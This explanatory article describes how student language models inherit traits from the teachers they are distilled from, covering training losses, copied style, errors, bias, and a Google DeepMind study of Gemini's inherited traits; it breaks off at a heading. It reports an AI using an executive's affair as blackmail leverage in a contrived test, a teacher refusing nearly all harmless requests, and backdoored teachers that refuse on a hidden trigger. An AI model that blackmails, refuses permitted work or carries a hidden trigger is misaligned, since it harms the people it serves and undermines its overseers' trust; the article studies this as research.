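# What models inherit from the models whose outputs they are trained on

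## What does a student model learn from a teacher's outputs?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and it learns its behaviour from the text developers train it on. People wrote nearly all of that text for the early models, but language models now write a good deal of it. In *distillation*, a developer collects an existing model's answers to many questions and trains a new model to reproduce them. The existing model is the *teacher* and the new one is the *student*. The student learns the skill the developer wanted, along with some of the teacher's phrasing, mistakes and dispositions. Researchers call a disposition a *trait* when they can measure it, such as a preference for one animal over others, a habit of style, or the rate at which a model refuses requests. Some traits reach the student even after developers delete every example that displays them. Researchers are still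 studying how this happens and whether models that learn from one another grow more alike over the generations.

### Pretraining, base models and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the tokens so far and computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The program draws the next token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The logits depend on the model's *weights*, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training starts from some setting of the weights, called the *initialization*, and changes them in small steps that lower the *loss*, which measures how far the predictions are from their target.

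Pretraining usually starts from random weights and trains a model on an enormous body of text to produce a *base model*. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its training data along with its models, trained its Olmo 3 base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It then trained them on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and on 50 or 100 billion more to accustom them to long documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

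A base model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers get a chat model out of it by *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which is further training on example prompts and answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the token $y_t$, after the prompt and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the supplied answer. Pretraining uses the same formula on ordinary documents. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so two fine-tunes of one base model share an initialization. Two models that their developers pretrained separately usually do not.

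### Three forms of distillation

Forms of distillation differ in where the text comes from and how much of the teacher's prediction the student receives. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) sort their experiments by these two differences in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*.

In *hard-label distillation*, the student trains only on the text of the teacher's answers. The loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ as above, where $y$ is now a teacher's *rollout* (one complete answer, including any reasoning that precedes it). Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the method doesn't need access to the teacher's probabilities. In practice, this means anyone who can obtain a model's answers can distill it.

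*Soft-label distillation* uses those probabilities. The idea grew out of model compression. According to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble in 2006, and Hinton and colleagues gave the method its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Write $c_t$ for the prompt plus the tokens before position $t$, $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $V$ for the vocabulary. The loss at that position is

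$$\ell_{\text{soft}}(c_t) = \sum_{a \in V} q(a \mid c_t)\,\log \frac{1}{\pi_\theta(a \mid c_t)}.$$

This sum equals the entropy of $q$ plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(q \parallel \pi_\theta)$, which measures the mismatch between the teacher's and student's distributions and is zero only when they agree. The entropy measures how spread out the teacher's probabilities are and does not depend on the student, so lowering the loss means lowering the divergence.

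An invented example shows what the student gains. Suppose a teacher has to name the capital of Australia, and only three candidates matter, with logits 4, 2 and 0. Softmax with a *temperature* $T$ gives candidate $k$ the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}},$$

where $s_k$ is its logit.

| Candidate | Logit | Hard label, if the teacher answers "Canberra" | Soft label, $T=1$ | Soft label, $T=2$ |
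|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Vienna | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

(Values are rounded to two decimals, so one column sums to 1.01.) The hard label gives Sydney and Vienna the same probability, while the soft label shows that Sydney is the likelier mistake. The soft label already ranks them this way at temperature 1, but Vienna has only about 2% of the probability there and little effect on the student. At temperature 2, the two wrong answers together have a third of the probability. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) makes the same argument for images, where high probabilities on several classes can mean that a picture lies near the boundary between them.

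A higher temperature also shrinks the gradients, which set the size of each training step, by a factor of about $T^2$. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* therefore multiplies the soft-label loss by $T^2$ (four, in the example) before averaging it with an ordinary loss on the correct labels.

Now suppose fine-tuning has raised the teacher's logit for Sydney from 2 to 2.5. At temperature 1, Sydney's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.18. The teacher still answers "Canberra" about four times in five, so a single written answer would probably not reveal the change, whereas the soft label shows it immediately. Hard labels carry the same information, because over many samples the teacher will write "Sydney" more often than before, but they are noisier and far more text is needed. Normal-looking text from a teacher is therefore weak evidence that its probabilities haven't shifted.

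Both methods share a weakness: the student trains on beginnings of answers that somebody else wrote. In use, it continues from its own. A student that has taken a wrong step in a calculation may find itself in a place no teacher's answer ever visited. Song and Zheng trace the worry to earlier work on imitation learning by Ross and colleagues, in which a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's path can, in the worst case, cost on the order of $\epsilon n^2$ over $n$ steps. *On-policy distillation* answers it by letting the student write. The teacher then supplies its probabilities at each position of the student's text, and the loss is

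$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t) \parallel q(\cdot \mid c_t)\big).$$

The student's distribution now comes first in the divergence, which is the usual choice here but not the only one. The order matters when the student cannot match the teacher exactly, which is generally the case for a small model. The soft-label loss above puts the teacher first, which pushes the student to cover everything to which the teacher assigns high probability. Putting the student first penalizes it for placing probability on tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. If the teacher's distribution has two peaks and the student can represent only one, the first loss spreads the student's probability across both peaks, while the second tends to concentrate it on one.

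A version that takes less compute scores only the token the student wrote, using the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student wrote "Sydney" with probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.12, the score is about −1.4, and training makes "Sydney" less likely. But a negative score does not identify the better token, as Song and Zheng point out. Training therefore does little to directly raise the probability of a correct answer that the student almost never gives. Askin and colleagues use this sampled version. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compute the divergence over the full vocabulary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Both methods are called on-policy distillation, so comparisons of their results should account for the difference.

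### Distillation in current models

Developers routinely train models on other models' outputs, as Olmo 3 illustrates. For its reasoning variant, Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues assembled about 2.27 million SFT examples. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, generated answers to prompts in mathematics, programming and precise instruction-following. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, generated the answers for chat and safety. Some answers came from earlier public datasets. For one set of programming prompts, QwQ-32B generated up to 16 answers per prompt, and the developers kept those that passed tests generated by another model, GPT-4.1.

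They then removed answers that mentioned other developers or date cutoffs, along with reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values, presumably because they expected a student to copy more than the skill.

The Olmo 3 models were trained on model-written text at other stages too. In preference tuning, a later stage that trains a model to favour the better of two answers, Qwen 3 32B wrote the better answers and the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the worse ones. Olmo 2 Instruct, a chat model from the previous generation, wrote exercises for the long-document stage of pretraining, so even the Olmo 3 base models learned partly from a chat model.

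Commercial developers also report using distillation. According to DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), the company replaced a stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward) with on-policy distillation. DeepSeek first trained specialists for separate domains, then distilled more than ten of them into a single student by minimizing a weighted sum of KL divergences. It used full-vocabulary probabilities because estimates from sampled tokens were noisy and often made training unstable. Meta's model card *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (August 2026) describes the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer as a distillation of the company's Muse Spark.

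### Two kinds of descent

These cases involve two kinds of descent that the word "family" tends to blur together. A model descends *by weights* from the model whose weights it started from, and *by outputs* from any model whose text or probabilities it trained on. Olmo 3 Think descends by weights from an Olmo 3 base model and by outputs from QwQ-32B and R1, among others. A *lineage* can follow either kind of link, and the two can lead to different ancestors.

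In laboratory experiments, the student often starts from the same model as the teacher and also trains on the teacher's outputs. Askin and colleagues, for example, fine-tune a copy of a well-behaved model on harmful answers to make the teacher, then start the student from the original model. If the student picks up a trait from the teacher, this design alone cannot show whether a student with unrelated weights would have picked it up too. Olmo 3 Think and its teachers have unrelated weights, or nearly so.

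### Three routes for a trait

The simplest way for a student to inherit a trait is from data that visibly shows it. If a teacher opens every answer with a compliment, the student trains on answers that open with compliments. Filtering the data can keep the student from learning the trait if the filter recognizes it.

A student may also learn a trait from data that show only related behaviour. In a research update of June 2026, the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind dropped the prompts most closely tied to a trait and found that the trait largely survived, because, as the team describes it, adjacent behaviour "leaks in". The team calls three behaviours *hereditary traits* that its Gemini model shows after SFT alone and that other models lack: expressions of negative emotion, doubt that the year is really 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test. The team traced the date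 confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher's answers, but the choice of teacher had little effect on the negative emotion, so a trait called hereditary may not come from the teacher.

Finally, a student can pick up a trait from data that has no meaningful connection to it. For example, a student trained only on number sequences from a teacher that prefers owls can come to prefer owls too. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*.

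Which route a trait appears to take depends on how well researchers can detect it in the data. If a filter misses faint instances of a trait, a visible route will look like a hidden one, and the DeepMind team lists this among its possible explanations. Soft labels make the routes harder to separate, because text that never mentions owls can come with probabilities that favour the word "owl". Definitions of subliminal learning also vary. DeepMind's update describes it as occurring between models with the same initialization. Tang and colleagues leave that condition out of their definition and treat it as something to test. This seems better, because including it would settle an open empirical question by definition.

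### Why a control student is necessary

A student trained on a teacher's outputs may share a trait with the teacher without having inherited it. The base model may have acquired the trait in pretraining, or the prompts, rather than the teacher's answers, may have brought it out. Fine-tuning on almost any data could also have changed the model enough to shift the measurement.

A *control student* deals with these alternatives together. It starts from the same base model and goes through the same training, on data from a teacher without the trait. The estimate of inheritance is the difference:

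$$\Delta = P(\text{trait} \mid \text{student of the trait teacher}) - P(\text{trait} \mid \text{control student}).$$

Suppose the base model shows a trait in 5% of its answers, the student in 20%, and the control student in 17%. Only 3 of the student's 15 percentage points of gain can count as inheritance, and the other 12 come from the training procedure.

Tang and colleagues gave their control students teachers that had not been trained to prefer an animal. In the hard-label experiments, the untuned base model wrote the control students' number sequences. For on-policy distillation, they made a "placebo" teacher by fine-tuning it in the same way as the real teacher, but on synthetic documents that never mentioned animals. Longer training on number sequences damaged the students' general ability to predict text, but the control students suffered similar damage without acquiring the preference,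 so damage alone does not explain the trait. The team also measured the animal word's probability on arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where it would be out of place, to check that training had not made the word more likely everywhere.

One control student is rarely enough, because two runs of the same training can differ by chance. Tang and colleagues compare students with the highest value that any control reached, and randomly reshuffle the results to estimate how often a student would exceed that value by chance.

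The choice of control teacher also limits what a comparison can establish. The DeepMind team trained one base model on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and swapped the model that wrote the answers. Differences between the resulting students therefore point to the answers rather than the prompts or the pretraining. But teachers from different companies differ in many ways besides the trait being studied, and swapping them does not show which difference caused the change. A placebo teacher, which shares its base model and most of its training with the teacher under study, leaves considerably fewer possible causes.

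## Which visible habits and errors does a student copy?

Researchers can count some traits in a teacher's text, then count them again in the answers of a student trained on it. Students copy layout and wording almost completely. They copy refusals and mistakes under some training methods and barely at all under others. A student's social bias often shifts in a direction that the teacher's bias doesn't predict.

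### Wording, layout and length

The early evidence comes from imitations of ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gathered nearly 90,000 ChatGPT conversations and answers, mostly from public websites. They fine-tuned the open base models GPT-2 and LLaMA, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on this data and compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on the same prompts. Because ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts, they also compared two sets of ChatGPT answers with each other, which gives a rough ceiling on how closely a student's answers could match.

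| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens of ChatGPT text | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Much of the change came in the first 20 million tokens, by which point the tone was at the ceiling and the correlation in length had reached 0.51. But the comparison is with an untrained LLaMA, which often fails to follow instructions. A student trained on answers written by people would probably have improved on some of these measures too.

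In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test. They first trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models (versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) wrote an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy fell only to 88.9% when they shuffled the words of each answer, which means that much of the difference between models lies in which words they use. The classifier was still right 73.1% of the time when they blanked out everything except the formatting marks.

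Paraphrasing and translation removed surprisingly little of the signature. Classifiers were 91.4% accurate after another model paraphrased the answers and 91.8% accurate after translation into Chinese, but only 58.1% accurate on one-paragraph summaries. These classifiers were trained on the rewritten text, so the figures show that the signature remains in it, but a classifier trained only on the originals might miss it.

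Sun and colleagues then checked whether students take on the signature. They fine-tuned two copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on answers to the same prompts, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's. A classifier told the two students apart 98.9% of the time. The students shared their initialization and their prompts, so the difference must come from the answers. In the converse experiment, they fine-tuned the base models of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%.

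Students also copy their teachers' grammatical habits. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that students mimic their teachers' preferred sequences of parts of speech, although overlapping word sequences are an unreliable guide to which teacher a student had. The method in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) identified DeepSeek-R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of all seven R1-trained models in its test.

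A coding agent's visible habits include the actions it takes. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32-billion-parameter student trained on its working sessions. The student used all the actions the teacher used, but chose among them less evenly, with 0.41 bits less entropy. The student's successful sessions resembled the teacher's only slightly more than its failed ones did, sharing 20.4% of the teacher's tool patterns compared with 19.3%. The comparison had no control student, and some of the shared actions could be due to software that offers an agent a fixed set of commands.

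Length is harder to explain as simple copying. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B each answer 52,000 general instructions, then fine-tuned both models and the larger LLaMA2-13B on each set of answers. Two of the six resulting students trained on their own answers and can serve as controls. Training on the other model's answers more than doubled the average length of LLaMA2-7B's and Mixtral's responses, while training on their own shortened it slightly. The source of the text therefore mattered, but the students can't simply have adopted their teachers' lengths. If LLaMA2-7B had doubled its length to match Mixtral, Mixtral should have become shorter when it trained on LLaMA2-7B's answers.

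### Why ability lags behind style

The ChatGPT imitations looked better than they were. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Gudibande and colleagues also tested the students on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics with Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT scored 31. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 17 before imitation training and 10 after, and the 13-billion-parameter version fell from 20 to 15.

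Training the same models on a much smaller data set, about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, raised the scores to 22 and 27. The student could therefore learn to answer such questions, but a broad collection of conversations contained too little that helped.

The SFT loss may explain why a student copies habits more readily than facts. A habit such as opening with an overview or listing points appears in a large share of the examples, so step after step moves the weights in roughly the same direction. The name of the actor who plays a minor character in a television series might appear once, after which thousands of steps move the weights in other directions. A base model has also seen countless lists in pretraining and only has to learn when to write one, whereas it has to store a missing fact from scratch. Gudibande and colleagues warn that training a model to give answers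 it has no knowledge to support may teach it to guess.

A more recent experiment separates learning a format from learning facts. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) gave a student, Qwen3-4B, chains of calculation in which each step requires looking up a memorized number. After on-policy distillation with the student's distribution first in the divergence (*reverse KL*), the student followed the step-by-step format perfectly but got most of the numbers wrong, writing 0135 instead of 8135, for example. With the teacher's distribution first (*forward KL*), the student recalled the numbers. The same teacher couldn't handle branching calculations, and forward KL didn't give the student that missing skill. In one such calculation, the student recalled every number but worked through them in the wrong order.

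Later distillation of reasoning models gave different results because the training data was different. A rollout from a model such as R1 includes both the working and the result, so every example shows a way of solving problems as well as a style. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares a student of R1 with a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from its base model. On competition mathematics, the student's vocabulary closely resembled R1's, particularly in logical connectors and words that make the reasoning sound like a person thinking aloud. Distillation can also improve ability. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained three students on correct answers to science questions from a Qwen3-32B teacher, and all three improved on unseen questions from the same exam, including its non-science subjects. Their scores on most other tests changed little. The 2023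 conclusion therefore holds for broad chat data and weak base models, but it shouldn't be extended to distillation in general.

### Refusals

Gudibande and colleagues trained student models on data that included ChatGPT's refusals, and the students learned to refuse in a similar way. The more ChatGPT text the students trained on, the less toxic their continuations of provocative prompts became.

Refusals that depend on a rare condition are harder to pass on. The teachers in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) had a *backdoor* that made them refuse almost every time a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Hard-label students inherited little of this behaviour, but students trained on the teachers' full probabilities (soft labels) could inherit substantially more. This fits the account of style above, since text seldom shows a behaviour that needs a trigger, while soft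 labels can still carry a trace of it.

A student can also avoid copying a teacher's constant refusals. *SafeSteer* (2026) steered a teacher so strongly toward safety that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, then used it for on-policy distillation with four base models. Neither the base models nor the resulting students refused harmless requests excessively. However, SafeSteer limits the distillation by design, so ordinary SFT on the same teacher's refusals might well lead to more excessive refusal. Tang and Yen found that when the training data contain no refusals, the teacher has no consistent effect on how often students comply with harmful requests, but their teachers barely differed in how often they complied.

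### Mistakes

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted an error in teacher models to test whether students would copy it. The task was to score eight items and return the scores as a list. They fine-tuned teachers from four model families on lists, a fifth of which stopped after the seventh item, and the teachers then made this error in 19% to 22% of their answers. Before distillation, the students made it at most once in 808 answers.

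Students trained on the teachers' text made the error about as often as the teachers did, with their error rates rising by 19 to 23 percentage points. On-policy distillation raised the rates by 13 to 23 points in 42 training steps with forward KL, but by less than 0.05 points with reverse KL.

The difference comes from how strongly each loss pushes on something the student hardly ever does. Let $p$ be the student's probability of the error at the point where it could occur, $q$ the teacher's, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ the log-odds. Treating this as a choice between two tokens, Li and colleagues derive the speed at which the student's log-odds move:

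$$\text{reverse KL: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)\,(\operatorname{logit} q - \operatorname{logit} p), \qquad \text{forward KL: } 2\eta\,(q-p).$$

With $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.0007$, the reverse-KL push is about $0.008\,\eta$ and the forward-KL push is about $0.4\,\eta$, roughly fifty times larger. Both vanish only when the student matches the teacher. The formulas predict which loss passes on the error, but not how fast, because real weights affect many decisions at once. When the team scaled the reverse-KL gradient up to the forward-KL size at this one decision, the student copied the error in both pairs of models they tried, which supports the explanation.

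Reverse KL may only delay such an error. Over 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs acquired it. When a Qwen3 student already made the error in as few as 0.11% of its answers, reverse KL raised its rate to at least half the teacher's within the original 42 steps. A developer could easily overlook the error, because a Qwen3 student produces almost perfect lists when it always writes its most probable token, and the error shows up when it samples its answers, as chat models usually do.

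These errors are dropped list items and faulty database queries, though, which differ from false statements about the world. Every list in the training data involves deciding whether to stop after the seventh item, so the student is trained on that decision thousands of times, while a false date doesn't recur in this way. In one planted error that is closer to invention, the teacher replaced a real product code with a particular false code ten tokens long. With forward KL, the student learned to depart from the real code but did not learn the teacher's false one.

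Teachers do put false statements into training data. For *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), a single LLM judge checked 40 training answers written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, an old and fairly weak model. It found a clear factual error, such as an invented minimum test score, in 11 of them, which puts the rate between 16% and 43%. The check covered only the training data, so it doesn't show how many of these errors the student repeated.

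Distillation can also make a student less accurate without teaching it any particular falsehood. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), students of every size left out fewer important points after training on a teacher's summaries. The 1.7-billion-parameter student of Qwen3-14B cut its omissions by 48%. But the smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, made more factual errors than before under both teachers. It may have learned how much a good summary covers without being able to state it all accurately. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students answered correctly before distillation but not after. It attributes many of the invented answers, mostly on knowledge questions, to overconfidence that the teachers had acquired in reinforcement learning and passed on. The analysis is qualitative and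 gives no rate, but together with the product codes it suggests that students pick up a tendency to make things up more easily than they pick up a teacher's specific inventions.

### Social bias and preferences

In an experiment by Shimabucoro and colleagues, training on teachers' answers changed the students' scores on tests of stereotyping, even though the prompts had nothing to do with social groups. When LLaMA2-13B was trained on LLaMA2-7B's answers, its score on the disability part of BBQ, a test of bias in question answering, rose from 7.71% to 13.88%, while its other BBQ scores tended to fall. In some cases, a student became less biased after training on a more biased teacher's answers.

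Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six students and by 40% in the worst case, Mixtral trained on LLaMA2-7B's answers. Only four students had a teacher other than themselves, so at least one of the five became more toxic by training on its own answers, which can hardly be inheritance. Shimabucoro and colleagues point to earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless, useful data weakened a model's safety training. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) tests inheritance more directly by varying the share of biased examples in model-written training data, and tracks gender and cultural bias across ten tasks. The paper describes the resulting pattern as complex.

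Preferences between answers follow the teacher more clearly. Shimabucoro and colleagues also had their students judge which of two answers was better. Mixtral chose answers from LLaMA2-based models 43.8% of the time after training on LLaMA2-7B's text, and 38.7% after training on its own. With the self-trained model as the control student, the inherited preference is about five percentage points.

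### Calling itself by another model's name

Chatbots sometimes claim to be another company's product. Users of Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, reported that it appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. People often take such claims as evidence of distillation, and *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) bases one of its two measures of distillation on them.

In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked 27 models up to 77 questions each about their identity, and seven models (26%) gave a confused answer. They stopped questioning a model after its first confused answer, so the 26% doesn't measure how often each model was confused. The most common mistake, in 63% of cases, was about who had created the model. By the time of these tests, Spark named itself correctly every time.

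A student could learn to call itself ChatGPT from ChatGPT's answers in its SFT data, or in pretraining from web pages where people have pasted their conversations with ChatGPT. iFlytek gave an explanation similar to the second. Pretraining on web text is a particularly good explanation for why GPT-4 sometimes identified itself as GPT-3, because text written before GPT-4's release could contain a great deal about GPT-3 and very little about GPT-4. A model that nobody has trained to give its own name may just produce the name that most often follows "I am" in text about chatbots. Leading questions can also contribute to these errors. Google's Bard said yes when a user asked in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it.

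Li, Zhuang and colleagues favour hallucination over reuse as the explanation for models that identify themselves as other models. They compared the models' outputs, including how often they use each part of speech, and found that the confused models write differently from the models they name. This is good evidence against a relabelled copy but weak evidence against distillation, because a student trained on some ChatGPT answers among much other data could learn the name and still write in its own way. Similar style wouldn't prove distillation either. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without Grok's answers and then tested it on them, it labelled 82.8% as ChatGPT's, which could reflect distillation, shared web data or similar training goals.

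A control student could help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of a base model on the same teacher's answers, with every mention of the teacher's name deleted from one set, and then ask both students and the base model who they are. If the base model already answers "ChatGPT", its web training data is enough to explain the name. If only the student trained with the names intact gives that answer, the name came from the SFT data. The Olmo 3 developers' filter against answers that mention other companies applies only to the SFT data, so it does not remove what the base model learned from web pages. Without such a test, a wrong name is a reason to look for distillation but is far from proof of it.

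### How closely students match their teachers

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that student image classifiers often make quite different predictions from their teachers, even when they have the capacity to match them exactly. In one experiment, where teacher and student were networks of the same design, adding artificial images to the training set brought the student's predictions closer to the teacher's but made the student less accurate on real test images. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement was always below 100%, although students that agreed more with their teachers tended to gain more from distillation.

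For language models, the link between agreement and quality looks weaker. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found no statistically significant correlation between how often a student agrees with its teacher and how well it performs, and on two sets of arithmetic problems the correlation was negative. These findings are compatible with the near-perfect copying of ChatGPT's layout, because a student can use lists as often as its teacher does and still give different answers.

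Imperfect copying can help when the teacher is wrong. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared small distilled networks, which classify sprays of particles from collisions, with identical networks trained without a teacher. Across 30 pairs, distillation more than halved the average divergence from the teacher. The students inherited some of their teachers' mistakes, but distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. It did harm in cases where the student would have done better alone, by pulling the student toward the teacher's errors.

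## Why can a trait survive when its examples are filtered out?

A developer can try to keep a student from copying a teacher's bad habit by deleting the answers that show it and training on the rest, but this often fails. Two of Gemini's hereditary traits, date confusion and blackmail, largely survived when researchers at Google DeepMind deleted the prompts most closely connected to them. When the researchers kept those prompts but took the answers from other models, the traits went away. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, then found the same pattern for blackmail with openly available models from different companies. Nobody knows exactly why deletion fails, but the experiments rule out some of the simpler explanations.

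### How Google DeepMind traced the traits

The team concentrated on SFT because of an earlier finding, which it describes in Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026). The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT, then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two kinds of model behaved much alike on tests of refusal, cheating at programming tasks and choices in ethical dilemmas, so the later stages had apparently changed little. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

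In its June 2026 study, the Google DeepMind team measured three traits, using another model to rate each one. To measure negative emotion, the team repeatedly told the model that its answer was wrong, and the rater scored the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. For date confusion, the team used 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often the model doubted, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year was 2026. The team adapted the blackmail test from one by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In that test, a model handling a company's email comes across evidence of an executive's affair that it could use as leverage.

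The method needs two sets of SFT data, one that produces the traits and one that doesn't. Gemini 3 Flash has all three traits after training on Gemini's SFT data, and Olmo 3 has none after training on Olmo's. The team then moved from one set to the other in steps.

The team first trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 randomly chosen Olmo prompts, with the answers that QwQ-32B and R1 had written for Olmo 3. If a trait survives this, neither Gemini's prompts nor its answers are needed to produce it. Next, the team trained a second student on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to the same prompts. If the second student has a trait that the first lacks, the trait must come from the answers. Finally, the team mixed Gemini's answers with those from the Olmo data to find out which answers matter.

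Date confusion and blackmail both appeared in the student trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but neither appeared in students trained on answers from Olmo or from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Across the teachers, a student's score tended to rise and fall with its teacher's, but the two scores didn't match. Teachers showed more date confusion than their students but less blackmail, so the students can't just be reproducing their teachers' rate of blackmail.

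A low blackmail score can also mean that a model failed to notice the opportunity, which is probably why Olmo 3 never blackmails anyone. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other students. But even when it noticed, it was the least likely of them to blackmail, so changing the teacher affected more than how often it noticed.

### Deleting answers and replacing them

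The team first mixed the answers at random. Date confusion rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to the share of answers that came from Gemini. Blackmail was noisier and appeared at a smaller share of Gemini answers. If a trait depended on a few decisive examples, it would be more likely to appear suddenly, in whichever mixtures happened to contain them.

The team then chose the prompts by content. A rater picked out 734 prompts (about 7% of the data) for which the Gemini or the Olmo answer mentioned a date, and 540 (about 5%) for which either answer involved roleplay. The team trained four students for each group. The table shows the results for date confusion with the date prompts and for blackmail with the roleplay prompts.

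| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo data | Present |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo data | Absent |
| Olmo data | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Present |

The main result, in the last two rows, is that a student that gets more than 90% of its answers from Gemini loses the trait if other models answer the few prompts that matter most, but keeps it if those prompts are missing. The team reports that filtering had failed in the same way for negative emotion in Gemini's own SFT data.

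The team calls these groups of prompts both sufficient and necessary for the trait. The first row supports "sufficient", but "necessary" is too strong, because the last row shows a student acquiring the trait without them. Deleting a prompt only removes the teacher's example, while replacing the answer also adds a different example. If Gemini's answer doubts a date and the replacement accepts it, the student now trains on accepting dates, and this may outweigh what it learns from Gemini's other answers. The team acknowledges that replacement changes the student more than deletion does and imitates filtering less well. So a successful replacement shows that changing a small group of answers can override a trait, but it doesn't show that the trait came mainly from the original answers.

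The team also tried three other groups: 210 prompts that got a refusal from Gemini or in the Olmo data, 89 refused prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, and 2,327 prompts for which an answer mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Neither these groups nor the roleplay group changed date confusion more than would be expected from a random group of the same size. Almost every group changed the blackmail rate. Gemini's answers to the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1% of the data, raised the blackmail rate in a student otherwise trained on the Olmo answers.

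These differences suggest that the two traits survive deletion for different reasons. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a role, and that a student that learns this tendency also learns to blackmail. Many kinds of answer could teach a student to play along without containing a threat, so a filter for threats would miss them. Date confusion seems to come mostly from prompts about dates. The team thinks it also fits with how Gemini answers everything else, and that the student therefore infers it from those other answers when the date prompts are removed.

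Negative emotion followed neither pattern. It fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, but which model answered Olmo's prompts made little difference. The team suspects that something in Gemini's SFT data encourages the emotion, perhaps frustrated answers to prompts that aren't in the Olmo data. Pretraining also seems to contribute, since the Gemini base model showed considerably more negative emotion than the Olmo base model after both were trained on Olmo data.

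### Blackmail in a student from another company

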